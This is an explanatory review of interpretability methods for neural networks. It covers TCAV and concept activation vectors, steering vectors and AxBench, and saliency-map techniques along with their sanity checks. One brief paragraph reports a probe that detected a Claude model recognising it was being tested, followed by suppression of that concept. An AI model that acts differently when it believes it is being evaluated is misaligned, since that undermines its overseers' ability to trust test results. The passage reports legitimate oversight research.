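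For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV scored the picture higher than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

They then showed saliency maps for two of these networks to 50 people on a crowdworking site. Each person saw four images at a time with their maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is evidence against the two kinds of saliency map in the test. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, because nobody tested how well people interpret TCAV scores, and a TCAV user has to suspect the captions before testing them.

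The medical example used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. At level 4, concepts that doctors use for the diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. This could explain why the model often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor who advised the group said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The group didn't test whether that would fix the errors.

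### Finding concepts automatically, and concepts in chess

In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues, including Kim, introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts to test with TCAV. ACE cuts images of a class into segments of several sizes and groups the segments that produce similar activations. Each group then serves as the example set for a CAV, and TCAV ranks the groups by importance. People still have to look at each group and decide what it shows.

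Kim and colleagues had also suggested that people might learn something from the concepts inside a network with superhuman ability. Thomas McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts from human chess theory in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained linear models to predict these concepts from the network's activations at different layers and stages of training, and many were predictable. This method is closer to a probe than to TCAV, because it doesn't measure a concept's effect on the chosen move.

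*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) lists the AlphaZero study among those that would have benefited from two further checks, one for mixed-up concepts and one for dependence on position in the input. Both are real concerns in chess. For example, a side with more pieces also tends to have more threats, so a direction for either concept may partly represent the other.

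### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied these problems with a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which they controlled the colour, texture, shape and position of every object. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet.

The user has to choose which layer to test, and the result can depend on that choice. In one Elements network, every layer contained enough information to recognize shapes with over 93% accuracy. Yet the "cross" concept seemed to raise the score for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. In the ImageNet network, the "stripes" concept raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

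To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class from 0, when the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The group suspects that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, in which case neither answer is wrong. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers, which will expose a disagreement, but the user still has to decide what it means.

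A CAV can also represent more than the concept it is labelled with. In one version of the Elements dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably wasn't using red and the score was misleading. This is not quite conclusive, because red always indicates a triangle in that dataset, and a network could use it as extra evidence without making any errors.

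One way to check for entangled concepts is to measure the angle between the CAVs of related concepts, and to treat a high score with suspicion if two CAVs point in similar directions. This check also showed that the CAV for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green". It can't undo the entanglement, though. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, the network may not learn to represent them separately.

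A CAV in a convolutional layer can depend on position because it has a separate weight for each channel at each position. If the stripes in the example images are always on the left, the CAV comes to mean "stripes on the left". To check for this, one can rearrange the CAV into the layer's original grid, compute the length of the part belonging to each position and display the lengths as a map. An uneven map shows that the CAV depends on position. Nicolson and colleagues also used this dependence to test whether a model's response to a concept varies with the concept's location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no differently from chance.

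They also tried to build CAVs for the signs that doctors use to recognize melanoma. The classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, barely better than guessing, when the comparison set was random images. Using images of skin without the sign instead raised accuracy to 60–75%. CAVs for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80–90%. TCAV may therefore work less well for the concepts experts care about than for visually simple ones.

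### Scores that change from run to run

A CAV depends on which images happen to be in the example sets, but its variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images used. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the TCAV score need not become more stable as the CAV does. If a concept has no real influence on an image, S(x) hovers around zero, and even very small noise can change its sign. TCAV scores are therefore least reproducible for borderline concepts.

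Averaging over many CAVs, as Kim and colleagues do, reduces the problem. But with a fixed supply of images, more CAVs means fewer images for each, and each becomes noisier. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the images for a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

contribution of image x = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by noise in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If the noise is normally distributed and positive and negative influences are equally likely beforehand, the contribution is the probability that the concept's true influence on the image is positive.

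If τ is 0.2 for every image in the zebra example, the image with S(x) = 0.2 contributes 0.84 instead of 1, and the overall score is 0.57 instead of 0.60. A different scaling reproduces the average over many CAVs with about a third less variance.

This addresses only the problem of noise. As the noise shrinks, the gradual count becomes a count of signs again, so a tiny but certain influence still counts as much as a large one. An entangled CAV will also produce the same misleading result more consistently.

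### Predicting what happens when a concept changes

Even a stable and well-separated CAV only describes the effect of an infinitely small step, while people usually want to know what would happen if the concept were present or absent. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measured this larger effect using restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews so that only one aspect changed, for example from good food to bad food, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. The researchers used language models to predict star ratings for the original and edited reviews, so they could compare the actual change in the prediction with the change that each explanation method estimated.

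A simple baseline beat an adapted version of TCAV and nearly all the other methods. The baseline found a different review with the desired combination of aspects and took the difference between the model's predictions for the two reviews. TCAV was at a disadvantage because it received no information about whether the review's description of the food had changed from bad to good or from good to unmentioned, but the baseline was still the better way to predict the model's behaviour.

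### From measuring a direction to adding it

Researchers can also take a large step along a direction and observe the result. This is the idea behind *steering vectors*, which became popular in work on language models from 2023. The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the desired property and one without:

steering vector = average activation on the first set − average activation on the second set

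new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The researcher chooses a strength α and adds the vector at that strength while the model generates text. A vector built from texts about baseball should make the model mention baseball.

This method, like the one for a CAV, uses two sets of examples to find one direction in one layer. Some versions of the two methods are almost identical. *PatternCAV*, one of the CAV variants that Schnoor and colleagues discuss, is the difference between the two sets' average activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes vectors for 500 concepts, each calculated by taking the activation for a prompt about the concept and subtracting the average over 100 unrelated nouns. This is close to Kim and colleagues' comparison with random images.

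The main weakness, the entanglement problem that Nicolson and colleagues found in images, also carries over. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of texts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, so the vector may encode those differences too.

Steering adds an intervention. TCAV only calculates how a class score would respond to a tiny push along the direction, whereas steering changes the network's output and so gives direct evidence that the direction affects behaviour. However, a large push can produce activations that the model would never reach by itself, and the text may then become incoherent.

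Turner, Thiergart and colleagues popularized the technique in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), using vectors that each came from a single pair of contrasting inputs. They thank Chris Olah for comments on a draft. Kim and colleagues had earlier thanked Olah for sharing early work on attribution to meaningful channels and for the code behind their concept visualizations. The circuits researchers therefore knew about concept directions from the start, but they wanted to discover the network's own directions instead of choosing concepts in advance.

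Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented concept directions as an alternative to circuits. They divided the work into *reading* (finding a direction for a concept such as honesty and monitoring it) and *control* (changing the model's behaviour through its internal representations). Their basic reading method records activations on a range of inputs and takes the direction along which pairs of activations differ most, so it can work without labels. Their methods raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

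They also argue that circuits are unlikely to explain a network fully, partly because networks can lose whole layers and still work. This conclusion seems too strong. Such redundancy makes circuits harder to find, but it could also result from several circuits doing the same job.

These later authors give the CAV little credit. Zou and colleagues cite Kim's paper once, in a list of earlier work on concepts as directions, and a 2025 history of steering by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford doesn't mention it. Wu's group traces steering to word vectors and to a 2016 study that used differences of averages to edit generated images, and credits a 2022 paper on language models with the term "steering vectors". The omission is partly fair, because Kim and colleagues never used CAVs to change a model's output, and they pointed to earlier work on concept vectors in generative models. But the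 CAV belongs in that history as a way of finding directions from examples.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering with it

The history appears in an appendix to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for finding and using directions. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. A language model wrote example texts for every concept, and the supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept.

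The benchmark tests detection and steering. Detection tests whether a method can distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It is scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering tests whether the method can bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

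| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Zou and colleagues' reading method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than every method that works on activations. Sparse autoencoders, which circuits researchers had put much effort into, did worse than a plain difference of averages on both tasks. This was partly due to the labels, because Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features, and they acknowledge that these descriptions tend to be shallow.

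The linear probe is the method most similar to Kim's original CAV, since both use the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary. It was among the best at detection and nearly the worst at steering. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described a likely reason in 2014, in work on brain recordings. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The concept changes only the first neuron, so its direction is (1, 0), but steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second. The same problem can distort a TCAV score, which is a good reason to prefer the difference of averages there too.

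Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defended the sparse autoencoders. They labelled each feature with the user-chosen Stack Exchange tag, such as "baseball", that best matched the posts in which the feature was active. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums the features then steered about as well as LoRA, though still less well than prompting. This suggests that bad labels accounted for much of the poor result. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that the autoencoder represented best. The autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that a user brings, whereas the user can train a CAV for it with only examples.

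Prompting cannot replace directions for every purpose. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a linear probe to detect when its model Claude Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested, and found signs of this in 8–17% of cases. The company then suppressed the concept inside the model to see how its behaviour would change. A prompt would hardly have worked for this, because an instruction to ignore the test would have revealed it.

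## Saliency maps: scoring the parts of an input

A saliency map gives every pixel in an image a number for how much it mattered to one class score, and people usually view the numbers as a heat map. Unlike TCAV, it covers one image instead of a whole class, and nobody has to choose a concept to test beforehand. There are dozens of ways to calculate the numbers, and many began as fixes for an earlier method.

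### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The size of each weight then shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a particular image it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights:

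wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. The method needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

The group also used the maps to locate objects. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they started from the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and extended the region with a colour-segmentation algorithm. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled object locations. The maps therefore contain rough information about where objects are.

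### Sharper maps, and maps for one class

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across both the object and the background. One response was to change the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the deconvnet, which runs a network backwards from a neuron to the image. The deconvnet did not produce sharp images for the higher layers of networks without max-pooling (a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region). *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) fixed this with *guided backpropagation*, which combines the deconvnet with the ordinary gradient.

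The three methods differ in what they do at a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient on if the ReLU's input was positive. The deconvnet passes it on if the gradient itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
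| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This removes the influence of neurons that lower the score, and the pictures become much cleaner. But the result is no longer the gradient of anything, so it is hard to say what the numbers measure.

*SmoothGrad* keeps the gradient and averages it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for anyone to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient for one pixel changed considerably. They therefore computed the map for many noisy copies of the image:

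SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × [map(image + noise₁) + … + map(image + noiseₙ)]

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and averaging more than 50 copies brought little improvement. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 images and found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than the plain ones. But the averaged maps may not be more accurate. As the group acknowledges, the network might really depend on scattered pixels, and averaging would then hide that dependence.

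Guided backpropagation has a different problem. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" looks nearly identical to its map for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, solved this by working in the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to things like object parts but still have a position in the image. For each channel *k*, with activation map Aₖ, they average the gradient of the class score over all positions. This gives the channel a weight αₖ for that class. The heat map is then

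map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose that for the class "dog" a fur channel has a weight of 0.5 and a wheel channel has a weight of −1. Where the fur channel's activation is 4 and the wheel channel's is 1, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. Where the fur activation is 0 and the wheel activation is 3, the weighted sum is −3 and the ReLU turns it into 0, so the map keeps only evidence for the class. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), was similar but required a particular kind of final layer. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks without retraining them.

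On the network VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a localization error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, however, with only 14 × 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate a cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, and the product shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. This fine detail is suspect, because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that it remains when the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers.

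### From sensitivity to contribution

A pixel's gradient is different from its contribution to the score. In a linear model, a pixel with weight 5 and value 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with weight 1 and value 0.9 contributes 0.9. The first pixel has the larger gradient, although the second contributes more.

The simplest fix is to multiply the gradient by the input, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for neurons. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of what setting the pixel to zero would do to the output. The maps look much sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. And if black is encoded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map would never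 highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognized the ball correctly.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also wanted to divide up the score itself. Their method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. A neuron *k* with relevance Rₖ gives each of its inputs *i* a share proportional to what that input contributed:

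share of input i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of a·w over all inputs of k)

Here aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to *k*. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −1, they receive relevance shares of 12 and −2, which again add up to 10. A negative share indicates evidence against the class.

Keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves the total but assigns every input the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against the prediction.

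Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in networks built from ReLUs, LRP's basic rule gives exactly gradient times input, provided that the constants *b* are included in the sums. The denominator at each step is the neuron's own activation, which cancels against the next step and leaves only the input's activation and a product of weights. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows more generally that LRP amounts to backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear function *f* replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. So on many vision networks the two methods produced the same map, even though their justifications were different.

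### Saturation and integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input doesn't help when the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat, where *x* could be the amount of evidence for a dog. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the output would have been 0 without the evidence. This effect, called *saturation*, can make a method assign low scores to the features that produced the high output.

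Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral reference input. They tested it on a network that classifies a DNA sequence as positive only if it contains two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring. They wanted a method that handles saturation and depends only on the function, a property they call *implementation invariance*. Their *integrated gradients* follow a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input *x*, and average the gradient along the way:

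IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole output.

That is no coincidence. Integrated gradients satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the two outputs:

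IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … = F(x) − F(x′)

In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps. If the scores don't add up as completeness requires, the steps are too coarse.

The method revealed problems in some models. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

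### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients fix saturation by asking for a comparison, and the answer depends on what the user compares with. Here is the same function at the same input, x = 2:

| Baseline x′ | f(x′) | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. With a baseline of 1, the input again gets no credit, because the network's output is already the same at the baseline as at the input.

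For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. They prefer a black image to one of pure noise, though both qualify, partly because black may show edges more cleanly. But a black ball would then score zero however much the network relies on it, because any pixel that equals the baseline has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. With a white baseline, the ball could receive a score, but white pixels would get zero. For text, they replace the numbers representing each word with zeros, which don't correspond to any word.

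*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several such choices in image networks and the assumption each makes about what it means for a feature to be missing. Users can also take the average training image, a blurred copy of the input, or an average over many baselines, but none of these is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, which people should report along with the map. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

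### LIME and SHAP

Some methods don't need access to a network's internals. The oldest covers part of an image with a patch and measures how the output changes. LIME (2016) tries many altered versions of an input and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, that approximates the network's outputs near that input. SHAP (2017) uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features on one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over the possible orders.

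Like integrated gradients, exact Shapley values add up to the total change in the output, but they may divide it differently. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, so only its growth raises the minimum. The Shapley value gives each input half, because in either order the input changed second produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. A more practical difference is the amount of computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and SHAP has to approximate the values.

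### Places without a computation

In October 2020, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras) still described saliency maps as the main line of work on interpretability. Convenience explains much of their prominence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that the methods fit naturally into deep-learning pipelines and are easy to implement. They don't need a labelled dataset like Broden or example images for a concept, and a doctor with no training in machine learning can look at the result.

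The maps were also easy to believe, because researchers had no correct maps to compare them with and often judged them by eye. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph looks right whether or not the network used the dog. Localization scores have the same weakness, because a map can score well by covering the object even when the network relied on the background. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf under the butterfly, which could be an error in the map or a sign that the network used the leaf.

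Even a correct saliency map doesn't show how the network combines the highlighted parts. Suppose a car classifier receives two numbers, x₁ for windows and x₂ for wheels, both equal to 1 in a particular photograph. One network computes x₁ × x₂ and another computes (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both output 1, and with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign ½ to windows and ½ to wheels in both. But if the windows disappear, the first network's score falls to 0 and the second's only to ½. The map is therefore the same for a network that requires both parts and one that adds up the evidence. It also wouldn't show whether the network checks that the windows are *above* the wheels, which Olah and colleagues could read from the weights of their car detector.

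Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". This gap is partly deliberate, since implementation invariance requires their method to produce identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their circuits differ. Grad-CAM does use the network's internal channels, but it adds up their contributions at each position, so the map doesn't show which channels the contributions came from. Gradients can also be computed for internal components, and researchers later used them to estimate which components belong to a circuit.

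## Testing saliency maps: randomized networks and later checks

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It needs no training data and no classifier, so its output cannot explain a classifier's prediction. But Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, closely resembled an edge detector's output. Someone who expects the network to rely on a bird's outline could take either image as confirmation.

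The group therefore destroyed what a network had learned and measured whether its saliency maps changed, instead of judging the maps by how they looked. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't show what the network learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test started with a trained network and its saliency map for one image. The researchers replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. Besides Inception v3, they used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

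In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They then trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of these labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't show how images relate to their labels.

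The group compared maps with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs
- SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each map

A plain gradient map and random noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

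| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |

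Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example from Adebayo and colleagues, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result because it multiplies gradients by the input. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 2 and 9. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −1 and 1, the products are 0, −2 and 9. If the random network's gradients are 1, 1 and −1, the products are 0, 2 and −9. The two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, but they are identical without the signs because the sizes come from the pixel values. In the experiment, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized,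 but a viewer could still make out the bird many randomization steps later.

Edges can also appear without multiplication by the input. The group analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. Inside a uniform area, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. Deeper networks may behave similarly, but the group didn't prove this.

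A faithful map has to change when the network starts computing something else, so passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness. It is not sufficient, because a program that drew new random noise for every network would pass with worthless maps.

### Can the task or the measure cause a failure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed some of the failures to the test images. A correct map for a network trained on MNIST should highlight the digit, but because the image contains nothing else, a map for a random network may highlight it too. The maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, could cause the same problem.

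To separate the effects of the method from those of the task, they designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the map for a random network. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso after training.

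Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, which refutes the broad claim that its maps are independent of the model. However, the evidence is a set of example maps, and in each task the relevant and irrelevant parts are far apart. This result doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph or an X-ray, where the map might look the same for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it on their tasks.

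Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned the measurements. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomization but well in an occlusion test. In that test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how much the network's prediction weakened. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, these methods clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. (Most of the group had helped to develop LRP.)

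Part of their explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.005. A low score counts as a good result in this test, and nothing scores lower on average than uncorrelated noise. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so plain gradients may owe some of their success to being noisy.

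Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Channels with large activations tend to dominate the output even under random weights. In residual networks, connections that skip a layer carry information past the random weights. When the group randomized one layer of ResNet-34, a residual network, its 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map ought to stay similar.

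So the similarity scores can't be used to rank methods, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on the maps. They don't dispute that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. The original result still shows that, on ordinary images, a convincing guided backpropagation map is poor evidence about what the network learned, though it doesn't show that the method fails in general. Anyone who wants to rely on such a map should first compute one for a random network on the same task.

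The occlusion results don't overturn this, because the occlusion test has the same weakness as localization scores. A map can do well just by highlighting the main object, since blurring that object will worsen almost any classifier's performance. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurred images are somewhat unnatural and that different ways of altering an image give different results.

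Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had examined this kind of measurement using a network trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced pixels, in order of saliency score, with either an average colour or random colours, and checked whether the results ranked the saliency methods in the same order from image to image. The rankings could be unreliable for individual images and could change with details such as the replacement colour. Metrics that were all supposed to measure faithfulness also disagreed with one another.

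### Shifted inputs and tiny changes

Two studies from 2017 took the opposite approach and kept the prediction fixed. In the first, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to the input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it. A neuron with weight *w* and constant *b* gives the same output for the shifted input *x* + *m* if its constant becomes

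b′ = b − wm

Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, and the neuron has a weight of 2 and a constant of 0, so its output is 1. A second network receives the same image with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its constant is raised to 2 to compensate. The pixel is now −0.5, and the output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1, even though the two networks give the same output for every image.

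On MNIST, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black image as the baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. The group then shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried.

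This is partly a problem with the baseline. MNIST digits are white on black, so a baseline of zero is a black image when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a white image when they run from −1 to 0. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. But the user has to know how the data was processed, and a careless or dishonest choice of baseline can produce almost any map. Guided backpropagation passes this test, although it failed the randomization test.

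In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for imperceptible changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They used gradients to find these changes, much as attackers do to fool a classifier. In one example, a network correctly classified a trailer truck before and after the change, but the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

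Even random changes had a large effect. The researchers took 512 ImageNet photographs and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate deliberately.

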